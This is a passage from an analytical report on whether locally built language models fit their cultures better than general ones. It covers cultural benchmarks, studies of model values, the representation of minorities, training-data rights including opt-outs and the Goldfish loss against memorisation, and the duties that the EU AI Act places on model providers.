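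Open-ended answers need human judges, but Chae and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers as one of the most challenging parts of their study. Using another model as the judge is cheaper but less reliable. In the Igbo test, model judges agreed with people on language quality but not on factual accuracy. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of texts adapted for Indian readers, found that model judges rated cultural relevance higher than five human raters did. The human raters also disagreed among themselves about some models.

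Scores for different countries may not be comparable either. In the tests that Chae and colleagues assembled, 43 of the 109 Chinese questions were about history, but only 13 of the 227 Thai ones. Another 50 Thai questions covered school subjects such as mathematics, so the researchers also reported results without them.

Disputed historical questions have no agreed answers to score against, so researchers compare a model's answers across languages. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found near-perfect agreement on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania. On the population history of Transylvania, which Romanians and Hungarians dispute, answers in Hungarian had an agreement score of 0.38 out of 1. *Same question, different history* (2026) uses 21 international disputes over who invented or discovered something. As a control, it adds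 magnetic resonance imaging, which has several claimants but is not disputed between countries, so the language should make no difference.

Another method is to compare a model's answer with a factual account and a revisionist account of an event, and see which it resembles more. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) does this for 500 events in 45 countries, but 84 per cent of the events come from seven countries, and no experts checked the accounts when the researchers collected them. The score depends on who wrote the factual account. A model could also match a national account closely because it repeats that nation's errors, and some governments would consider that a good fit.

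### A test written from inside the culture

Branco and colleagues tried to write questions that avoid these problems. Their test, Tuguesice-PT, published in April 2026, has 327 open questions on Portuguese culture. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote them, and a separate team checked them. The researchers did not define Portuguese culture for the students, but they set rules for the questions:

- A question must be short and factual, with a single correct answer that is not a list or a yes or no.
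- Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer, and it must not depend on recent news.
- The question should sound like casual conversation, without naming Portugal or using other proper names. A writer may ask when the republican revolution took place, but not which Portuguese city people call the Venice of Portugal.
- The answer should be different in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries.
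- Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models should get it wrong.

For comparison, the team made a Portuguese version of BLEnD with 232 questions. It ran both tests on two sizes of Gervásio, a model tuned for European Portuguese, and on the Llama models it was built from. It then repeated the tests with cultural prompting, telling each model to assume it was a Portuguese person and the question was about Portugal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

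| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only | Tuguesice-PT, with cultural prompting | BLEnD-PT, question only | BLEnD-PT, with cultural prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
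| Sabiá 7B (tuned for Brazil) | 8.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

Without cultural prompting, the larger Gervásio beat its Llama base by 14 points on the new test, but by less than 2 on the BLEnD version. Branco and colleagues conclude that their rules make a test better at distinguishing tuned models from untuned ones. This holds for the larger pair, but for the smaller pair the difference is 1.5 points, or five questions, which could be chance.

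With cultural prompting, Gervásio's lead disappears, and Llama scores slightly higher at both sizes. Llama evidently had most of the facts already but didn't default to Portugal when answering questions in Portuguese. This suggests that the tuning changed the model's default country rather than its knowledge of Portugal. Branco and colleagues regard the extra points from cultural prompting as inflation, because people don't normally tell a chatbot where they live. That is true, but a company or ministry that runs a chatbot can add the instruction once for all its users, at almost no cost.

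The rules account for part of this result, because a question that names no country and has a different answer in Brazil tests which country the model assumes as well as what it knows. The scoring is also crude, since a program marks an answer correct only if it contains the expected text. And the study gives no score for Portuguese people, so it doesn't show whether everyone educated in Portugal knows the answers.

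### Requirements of a sound test

A test of whether local training improves cultural fit needs at least the following:

- **Models of equal size.** Moving from the 8-billion-weight Llama to the 70-billion-weight one added 16 points on Tuguesice-PT, more than tuning added at either size. A large local model that beats a small general one may owe its lead to size alone.
- **The base model as a control.** Both models should get the same prompts, with and without cultural prompting. If the base model catches up once it knows the country, the builder could have saved the cost of training.
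- **Open answers.** The prompt should leave the model to choose the cultural details. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) turned a multiple-choice question about wedding drinks into a request for a story about people drinking in a given country. For questions of value, the tester should use several wordings and accept a refusal to take sides as an answer.
- **Raters from several groups in the society.** Nine students can't speak for pensioners or farmers. Raters should differ in age, region, education and religion, and the tester should publish each group's ratings separately. If a model pleases graduates in the capital and annoys everyone else, an average would hide it.

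## Whether locally built models fit their cultures better

Locally built models don't always fit their cultures better. Korean models have shown an advantage on Korean culture, but a Thai and a Nordic model scored no higher on their own cultures than the Llama model they were built from. Large general models usually outscore all of these. A model's country of origin also doesn't reliably predict the values in its answers.

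### The argument for local fit

Local builders collect more text from their own country, so the training data covers more of the country's facts, customs and disputes. They also have native speakers write example answers and choose between alternatives, which should teach the model local manners and values. The model should then suit local users better than one built in California or Hangzhou.

Builders do all these things, but evidence is needed that their work changes the model's answers enough for users to notice. Adding 200 billion tokens to Llama 3.1 increases its training text by little more than 1 per cent. Much of the tuning material may also come from a foreign model.

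Even ratings by local people may teach a model mainly to be helpful, and little about their values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factual accuracy.

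### Ten models in six languages

Chae and colleagues directly tested whether locally built models fit their cultures better. They gave ten models 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Made in | English | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
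| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | US | 100.0 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-123B | France | 99.0 | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 99.0 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperClovaX | South Korea | 85.0 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama3-8B | US | 97.0 | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 92.0 | 86.7 | 55.0 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
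| Qwen2-7B | China | 95.0 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Exaone3-7.8B | South Korea | 91.0 | 69.5 | 53.2 | 44.8 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thailand | 93.0 | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Sweden | 83.0 | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

Outside English, a locally built model came first only in Chinese, where Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o by 85.3 to 81.7. GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX by 87.6 to 71.7 in Korean and Typhoon by 72.7 to 45.8 in Thai. The Thai comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on Thai, because Chae and colleagues count GPT-4o among the models with more than 70 billion weights, while Typhoon has 8 billion.

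The six small models allow a fairer comparison. Exaone leads in Korean, but only by about three questions over Qwen2-7B. In Chinese, Qwen2-7B is 30 points ahead of the next small model, and in French it also beats Ministral, the French-built model. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are both built on Llama3-8B, and both score slightly below it in their home languages, by about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian. The safest reading is that local training made no difference to these scores.

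The Chinese result looks less impressive on inspection. Qwen2-7B got the same score as Qwen2-72B, a model ten times its size. The questions came from C-Eval, a public collection of exam questions that Alibaba also uses to show how well its models perform in Chinese, so both models may have been trained on similar material. Native speakers rated GPT-4o's free-form answers about Chinese customs 4.2 out of 5 for cultural fit, and Qwen2-72B's 3.8.

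The better evidence for local training comes from HyperClovaX. It scores 12 points below Mistral-123B on average in the other five languages, but 14 points above it in Korean. Korean training can explain that reversal, while general ability can't. HyperClovaX still scores below GPT-4o in Korean.

Nordic-Llama3 may show a weaker form of the same effect. It scored 14 points lower than Llama3-8B in English and 25 lower in Thai, but only one point lower in Norwegian. The Nordic text may have protected its Norwegian while the training damaged its other languages. A Norwegian user would still have gained nothing by switching to it.

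Chae and colleagues also recruited 15 native speakers, who rated answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The models answered questions about local customs and continued a passage from a well-known novel. Some of the ratings are kinder to local models than the exam scores:

- In Korean, Exaone scored 4.0 for cultural fit on the questions about customs, well ahead of the next small model, Qwen2-7B, at 3.4.
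- In the Korean story, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o 4.3.
- In Thai, local training raised fluency from 1.0 for Llama3-8B to 3.0 for Typhoon, but cultural fit went down from 3.5 to 3.0.
- In Norwegian, Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8 for cultural fit, against 2.9 for Llama3-8B and 5.0 for GPT-4o.

Typhoon's training evidently enabled it to write readable Thai, a benefit that multiple-choice tests don't measure. It doesn't seem to have learned much about Thai customs.

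These ratings come from very few people. The Thai scores are all multiples of a half, which suggests two raters, and the Korean story scores are multiples of a third, which suggests three. HyperClovaX's lead over GPT-4o would then equal one extra point from one rater. All the raters had at least an undergraduate education.

Another problem with the Norwegian result is that the model came from Sweden, where AI Sweden built it for several Nordic languages. Chae and colleagues considered the Finnish-built Viking models instead, but these did worse in Norwegian. The result is therefore some evidence of how regional models do in a neighbouring country, but little evidence of how a Norwegian-built model would do in Norway.

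All ten models are also old by now, so newer ones may compare differently.

### Newer national models

The newest large comparison, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model notices a local taboo without being asked about it. Native speakers helped select 100 everyday requests for each of ten countries, and every request includes a cultural mistake as an incidental detail. In one, a Turkish speaker asking for help with something else mentions a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. A model passes if it points this out.

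Ten general models detected the problem in 49.9 per cent of cases on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 76.1 per cent. The researchers also tested 27 national models, three from each country except the United States. Most of these scored below 15 per cent, and Lucie from France, Teuken from Germany and WiroAI from Türkiye scored zero.

Many of the national models are small, which accounts for part of the gap. But the test also included bigger models, such as ALIA from Spain, the 105-billion-weight Sarvam model from India and SK Telecom's A.X K1, and Choi and colleagues report large gaps for several of them.

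Lack of local text can't be the whole explanation, because two big general models did just as badly. Llama 4 Maverick scored 11.5 per cent and Mistral Large 3 scored 13.8. Mistral is a French company, but its model detected only 11 per cent of the French mistakes, compared with 32 per cent of the American ones. The general models identified 83.2 per cent of the taboos when asked about them more directly. They had information about most of the customs but failed to apply it, so training a model to check for such details might help more than adding local text.

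The test rewards a model for raising cultural issues, but some users would rather it just did the task. The test therefore measures cultural alertness more than general fit. It also has no base-model controls, so it can't show whether local training made any of the 27 models better or worse.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, found more encouraging results by separating cultural knowledge from language skill. They asked about 80 models cultural questions and general questions, both in English and in one of 13 local languages. They then estimated each model's ability, θ, from

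probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

where b is the difficulty of the question. A model may do badly on Greek questions about Greece simply because its Greek is poor. To remove that effect, the researchers calculated

knowledge gap = (θ in Greek − θ in English, cultural questions) − (θ in Greek − θ in English, general questions)

A positive gap means that asking in Greek, for example, helps more with Greek culture than the model's general command of Greek would predict. The gap was positive in 98 per cent of cases in the main comparison, and it was larger for models from the region. In Chinese, it was 1.44 for models made in China and 0.74 for the others. In Arabic, it was 1.25 for models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for the others.

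Five models adapted to one language gave a mixed picture. The last column compares each with the average general model in the same language.

| Adapted model | Language | Knowledge gap | Difference from general models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | 0.94 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | 1.16 | +0.40 |
| Krikri-8B | Greek | 0.83 | +0.32 |
| PersianMind | Persian | 0.69 | −0.16 |
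| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | 0.54 | −0.16 |

A difference of 0.4 raises a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish, but in Persian and Arabic it mainly improved the models' command of the language.

That claim slightly overstates the results. The gap measures a model's performance against its own performance in English, so a Greek model could also show a larger gap because it had become worse at discussing Greece in English. The comparison also uses the average for general models rather than each adapted model's own base. The results do show that the benefit of adaptation varies from case to case.

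Evidence from Southeast Asia is more favourable. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on whether one statement follows from another when the answer depends on local knowledge from eight countries. Models adapted to the region did better, as did models given a prompt about the culture, but all scores were low. Several of the researchers work for AI Singapore, which builds regionally adapted models.

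More local-language data doesn't always improve a model's cultural fit. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a given stereotype. The models answered yes far too often. With English prompts, three small models correctly rejected only 13 to 21 per cent of the stereotypes that are not familiar in the United States. Further tuning on examples in the local language reduced these errors, but increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to 200,000 didn't bring steady improvement. The examples were ordinary requests unrelated to stereotypes, so more relevant ones might have worked better.

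### Whether models take on their makers' values

Negru and colleagues concluded that models reflect the values of the country where they were built, while Luther and Brown found Chinese models closer to American survey answers. Examining the Chinese models individually removes much of the conflict between these findings.

Negru and colleagues' main result uses only the debate statements on which the two American models differed from the two Chinese ones. The table uses all the relevant statements, with each model answering in its developer's main language. It gives scores from −2 to 2 on each of Hofstede's six dimensions.

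| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

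DeepSeek is closest to Llama on five of the six dimensions, and Qwen is closest to GPT on four. On power distance, the averages for the Chinese and American models differ by less than 0.1, while the two American models differ from each other by 0.42. Negru and colleagues say that Qwen fits Chinese survey results well and that DeepSeek often doesn't.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek by a different method. They gave six models Hofstede's survey in English and in Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer for a particular country. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 scored closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when prompted in Chinese to answer for China. When prompted in English with no country instruction, they were 69 and 76 points from the American scores, summed over the survey's six dimensions.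 Only GPT-4.1, an American model, came within 90 points of China, the researchers' limit for a strong match, and it did so when prompted in Chinese.

The exact distances aren't very reliable. *The American Ghost in the Machine*, by the same researchers, used 50 simulated respondents instead of 20 and put V3 at 97 points from the United States and V3.1 at 52, reversing their order. But both models were on average more than 240 points from China, so noise of this size doesn't change the main result.

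Both methods have a built-in bias. Luther and Brown changed the survey questions to ask about "the average person", so a model's answers may describe the people who appear most in its training data. Negru and colleagues used statements about topics such as the American Electoral College and Brexit, which aren't an obvious way to test for Chinese values. The four models also helped label the values each statement expressed. Four people checked 56 of the 281 statements, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

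DeepSeek's models lean towards American answers under both methods, and Qwen leans towards Chinese ones in the one study that included it, so the developer's country doesn't determine a model's values. Deliberate effort may not determine them either, since Spliethöver and colleagues note that DeepSeek had removed text with specifically American views from the training data of an earlier model, V2. These are all general models with users around the world, so a model made for one country could turn out differently.

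Matching survey answers may not matter much in practice. Yao and colleagues had people complete a values questionnaire and then rank the values that guided their judgement in concrete situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An AI model translated the situational values into the questionnaire's categories, which may have made the link look weaker than it is. Still, a model that matched China's survey averages perfectly could give advice that few people in China would follow.

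### Telling a model which culture to assume

Cultural prompting was enough to eliminate Gervásio's lead over Llama on questions of fact, but it works less well on questions of value. Luther and Brown told eight models to answer for each of six countries in turn, and the answers of seven moved closer to the target countries overall. DeepSeek V3.1's total distance from the six fell by 24 per cent, from 1,037 to 792 points. Luther and Brown report 31 per cent, apparently because they divided by the smaller total. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose answers moved further from the target for five of the six countries, raising its total distance by 27 per cent.

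| Target country | Change in the eight models' total distance |
| --- | --- |
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

The models failed most clearly on France. Every model told to answer for France was closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. Mistral Large, a French model, was 212 points from France and 132 from the United States. One reason may be that the models gave democracies a low score for power distance, while Hofstede's score for France is high. No model got within 90 points of China, and the models failed to reproduce Japan's very high score on the dimension Hofstede calls masculinity.

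Naming the country in the prompt improves cultural fit more than prompting in the local language does. In Luther and Brown's comparison of languages, the six models' total distance from China was 1,350 points with plain English prompts and 1,145 with plain Chinese ones. Telling the models in English to answer for China reduced the distance to 948, while the same instruction in Chinese reduced it only to 1,059.

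Yao and colleagues found that such instructions also improve regional models and models fine-tuned on cultural data. Even then, a small random sample of a community's members came closer to the whole community's answers than the models did, and the models' answers varied too little. In nearly all the cultures tested, the models' answers were closer to what people thought their community believed than to what they believed themselves. A model told to answer as a Singaporean may therefore repeat a stereotype that Singaporeans hold about their own community.

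### Minorities within a nation

A national model may also entrench one version of the national culture. Much of a country's text comes from newspapers, official documents and schoolbooks, which mostly use the standard language and describe the majority's customs. Training the model on preferred answers then pushes it towards one way of responding. If schools and ministries adopt the model, its version of the culture gains an authority that a foreign chatbot never had.

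Yao and colleagues surveyed 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and compared groups by age, sex, region and ethnicity. On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference between groups within a culture was 0.306, close to the 0.354 between cultures. Small groups differ partly by chance, but a single demographic group also represented the whole community less well than a random sample of that community did. A model that fits the average Singaporean could therefore fit many Singaporeans about as badly as a model made for another country.

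Models that imitate members of a culture match some groups better than others. In the same study, they matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than members of smaller groups, such as Eurasians. Using such imitations as training data is much cheaper than hiring people, but it would pass the same gaps on to the new model.

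Ordinary quality control can also have this effect. Yao and colleagues set out to capture variety and recorded personal views separately. But when participants described what their community expects, reviewers had to fail any principle that "represents only a very small minority viewpoint". The rule keeps out mistakes and eccentric claims, but it would also keep out the customs of a small community.

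Tests of cultural fit also often cover only the majority. Chae and colleagues wrote their questions in Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards, and left out Nynorsk. Choi and colleagues tested India only in Hindi and did not cover dialects systematically. A national model could do well on its country's test and still be useless to someone who writes Nynorsk or speaks Tamil.

None of this shows that a national model serves minorities worse than a general one does, since GPT or Gemini may be even less accurate about Eurasian families in Singapore. To find out, someone would have to compare a national model with its base separately for each group.

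Defenders of open-weight models reply that any group can take the weights and adapt them again, which the owner of a closed model can forbid. The Typhoon team in Thailand has tried to make this easier. *Typhoon-S* (2026) presents a method for turning an open model into a local assistant using the resources a university group would have. The team has published the data and two small models, one for Thai law. But the team acknowledges that smaller research groups, and even national projects in poorer countries, have difficulty adapting open models.

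A minority faces the same difficulty, but more severely. It needs text, people to write and check examples, and someone who knows how to train a model without making it worse. The communities that a national model serves worst are likely to have the least of all three. Even with tens of millions of Thai speakers and the backing of a large company, the first Typhoon model built on Llama 3 gained nothing on Thai exam questions.

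A community that produces its own version still has to get people to use it. Pupils will use whichever model their school has chosen, usually the national one. For small groups, it may be more practical for the national project to do the work itself, as the Apertus team did for Romansh.

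## Rights in the training data: copyright, privacy and community control

Builders of local models often claim that they gathered their training data lawfully and that the big American and Chinese companies did not. Two projects have gone unusually far to back this up. The Apertus team left out websites that object to AI training, and the builders of GPT-NL, a Dutch model, set out to use only text they had permission to use. Most local projects can't say the same about most of their data, because they start from a foreign base model already trained on whatever its developer collected. Some language communities object even to lawful collection, because they want to decide who profits from their language.

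### Leaving out websites that object

A site's owner can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. In the EU such an objection can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice. Research organisations may do this for scientific purposes even if the copyright owner objects.

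Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but its archive still holds pages collected before mid-2023, when site owners began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to everything collected since 2013. They downloaded robots.txt from the million English and the million non-English sites with the most text. If a site's file blocked at least one of the AI crawlers on their list, they dropped every page from that site.

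This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages, mostly the larger European ones. The rule may go further than many owners intended, because the team treated a block on OpenAI's crawler as a refusal to everyone. Owners of 82 per cent of the removed English documents had blocked that crawler.

The opt-out system also has gaps. The team kept text from any site whose robots.txt it could not retrieve. A small newspaper in a small language is less likely to be among the top million sites, so its objection may go unnoticed. Articles from sites that opted out can still enter the data when other sites republish them. Most of the web text in Apertus is there because nobody objected, but an owner who has never thought about AI crawlers has not given consent.

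### What honouring opt-outs costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its builders respect opt-outs. Several of these researchers also worked on Apertus. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of English text, with and without the sites that had opted out. For a third model, they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers.

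| Training text | Average score on ten tests |
| --- | --- |
| All sites | 42.5 |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8 |
| Without those sites or the news publishers | 42.6 |

The differences are too small to matter. The second model's lead comes from a single test, and without that test the first model would be 0.3 points ahead.

Leaving out opted-out sites hurt performance more clearly in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without these sites, then trained it on 100 billion more. When this last stage restored the major medical sites, the model scored 63.0 instead of 61.4 on biomedical research questions, and 46.9 instead of 44.5 on a set of health and science claims. Models trained without opted-out sites also did somewhat worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead them.

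These models are small and scored 32 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so they may be too weak to show the effect of the missing text. The training text was all in English, and many other English sites repeat what a newspaper reports. A language with three newspapers lacks that duplication, so losing one could do far more damage. The study is good evidence that an English-language model can be trained without opted-out text and lose little performance, but it is weak evidence about a model for Basque.

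### Personal data and licences

The Apertus team masked email addresses, bank account numbers and the IP addresses that identify devices on the internet. A program can find all of these because they follow fixed patterns. The team skipped the masking for code and mathematics, where too many harmless strings look like personal data. Pattern matching also can't find a sentence that names a woman, her village and her illness. In a language with few speakers, even a story without a name may be enough for neighbours to recognise someone.

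The team applied a stricter rule to program code and instruction-tuning examples than to the web text, accepting only material with a permissive licence. It rejected datasets whose licence forbids commercial use, requires users to share their own work on the same terms, or is unclear.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured the licence filter's effect by tuning an unfinished 8-billion-weight version of Apertus on an existing collection of examples, with and without the filter. They report that filtering lowered scores by an average of 5.8 per cent, while a plain average of their 13 published scores gives a drop of nearly 7 per cent. The entire drop comes from MMLU, which they scored in two ways. The other 11 scores average the same with and without the filter.

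Under the stricter scoring, the MMLU result fell from 51.3 to 25.3 per cent, but the model lost only 2.9 points on a version of the exam in 15 languages, which didn't require step-by-step answers. The filter probably removed examples that showed the model how to set out its answers, and a builder could replace those without breaking anyone's licence.

The filtering did not keep out all disputed material. Apertus was trained to prefer better answers partly on text generated by Llama and Qwen models, and nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows exactly what those models were trained on.

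### How the Goldfish loss prevents recitation

A model can memorise a passage and later repeat it word for word, which may infringe copyright or expose private information. The Apertus team tried to prevent this with a change to the training loss that Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, had proposed:

L = −(1 ÷ |G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model gives it after reading the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if the training program skips it. |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but the program does not train it to predict them.

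To recite a passage, a model must produce every token correctly in order. It has not memorised the token at a skipped position, so it must predict that token from general patterns in the language. If the prediction is wrong, the text no longer matches the original, and the model no longer continues with the tokens it memorised.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a passage of 256 tokens. Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999. It then recites the whole passage with probability

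0.999²⁵⁶ = 0.77

If the program skipped one token in three, and the model predicted each skipped token correctly with a probability of 0.95, the chance of it reproducing the passage would fall to about 1 per cent.

Apertus skips only one token in 50, or about five in such a passage. With the same probabilities, the chance of a full recitation would still be 60 per cent. If the model guessed each skipped token correctly only half the time, the chance would drop to 2 per cent. The protection is therefore weaker for predictable text, such as a legal formula, than for a poem.

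The program must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears. If it chose them at random, it would eventually include every token of a passage that appeared often enough. It therefore calculates a number from the preceding tokens (50 in Apertus), which is always the same for the same tokens, and skips the next token if that number falls within a fixed range.

In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating them 100 times. The model memorised 84 articles word for word with the ordinary loss, but none when the loss skipped one token in four. Skipping makes training somewhat less efficient because the model learns from fewer tokens. Apertus skipped about 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens.

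### The memorisation test

To test this in Apertus, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the finished models up to 5,000 tokens from the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the original reappears in the right order, even with other words in between. Unrelated text scores about 0.18 because common words match by chance.

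| Times the 70B model saw the passage | Rouge-L | Longest exact run, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.178 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 5 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 6.5 |

These figures come from tests in which Apertus always picked the most likely token. It tends to repeat itself in that mode, which could by itself keep the scores low, so the team ran the test again with tokens drawn at random according to their probabilities. The text became as varied as normal writing, and the scores stayed just as low.

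The averages hide some failures. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from famous texts such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts, with different line breaks and spacing. A difference of one token changes which tokens the program skips, so the copies together reveal the whole text. Popular song lyrics and much-quoted modern poems, whose authors may still be alive, are presumably at the same risk.

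The method also doesn't stop someone who already has a text from checking whether a model was trained on it, by measuring how well the model predicts it. The better of two such tests by Hans and colleagues still recognised more than 60 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of other texts. This makes it harder to keep a leaked medical file secret, but it can help an author prove that a developer used a book.

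Even if the Goldfish loss keeps a model from reciting its training texts, the developer may not have been allowed to copy them. Only the selection of texts determines what the model is trained on.

### Paying for text instead

The developers of GPT-NL sought permission to use training data beforehand. TNO, a Dutch public research organisation, is developing the model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, on a starting budget of €13.5 million. According to TNO's *GPT-NL*, they train it from scratch so that it does not inherit copyright problems or personal data from an existing model.

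The GPT-NL project's biggest success was an agreement with the association of Dutch commercial news publishers, which supplied decades of archives from newspapers, news sites and broadcasters. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports the project's claim that no AI developer had previously reached a paid agreement with all of a country's major publishers. Data suppliers receive part of the revenue and can join a Content Board that has a say in the model's future. The national library contributed out-of-copyright texts.

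Needing permission limits how much text a builder can get. Besides Dutch, the freely licensed part of GPT-NL's training data has about 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion of German and Danish. By comparison, Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens. *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL*, TNO's progress report from February 2026, compares the model favourably with "ChatGPT-3" at tasks such as summarising, though this is a low bar in 2026.

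The team also had to give up its original plan to let suppliers withdraw at any time, because it can't retrain the model whenever one leaves. It now offers departing suppliers either measures to keep their content out of the model's answers or continued payment until a new version replaces the old one. The progress report says the team wants suppliers to be able to leave, but their texts stay in the model's weights until the next version.

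These obligations are one reason GPT-NL is less open than Apertus. TNO publishes the code and describes the copyrighted texts without releasing them, but it gives out the weights only under a controlled licence. The licence lets TNO know who uses the model and tell them when a supplier opts out. Users also pay, because the government grant requires the project to recover its running costs.

Anyone can download Apertus without registering. Its developers offer a filter based on people's requests to delete personal data. They advise users to download an updated version of it every six months, but they can't make anyone do so.

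It is not yet known how well GPT-NL works in wide use. The first five pilots started in early 2026, three financed by the Dutch interior ministry and two run by project partners. TNO planned a broader release for the second half of the year, but in November 2026 TNO was still describing trials, including one in the newsrooms of the publisher DPG Media.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts four main duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the EU market. Two of them don't apply if the provider releases the model as free and open-source.

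| Duty | Ordinary release | Free and open-source release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Yes | Yes |

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus 70B used 6.7 × 10²⁴, which is below that threshold.

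The exemption covers fewer models than people usually call "open". Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither would GPT-NL's paid, controlled licence. Providers of exempt models must still meet the two duties about training data, so an open release doesn't free them from the copyright rules.

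Under the same guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Prelude took about 5.5 × 10²³, so its builders have these duties. Many smaller models trained from scratch fall below this threshold.

#### When an adapter becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission calls this threshold indicative and says it may revise it as the technology develops. The new provider has to document only the modification and the new data.

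Most projects fall far below the one-third threshold. In the earlier example, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 300 billion more tokens takes 2 per cent of the computing used to train the original model. Reaching a third would take 5 trillion tokens, more text than most languages have. SEA-LION version 3 used about 1.3 per cent of the computing used to train its Llama base.

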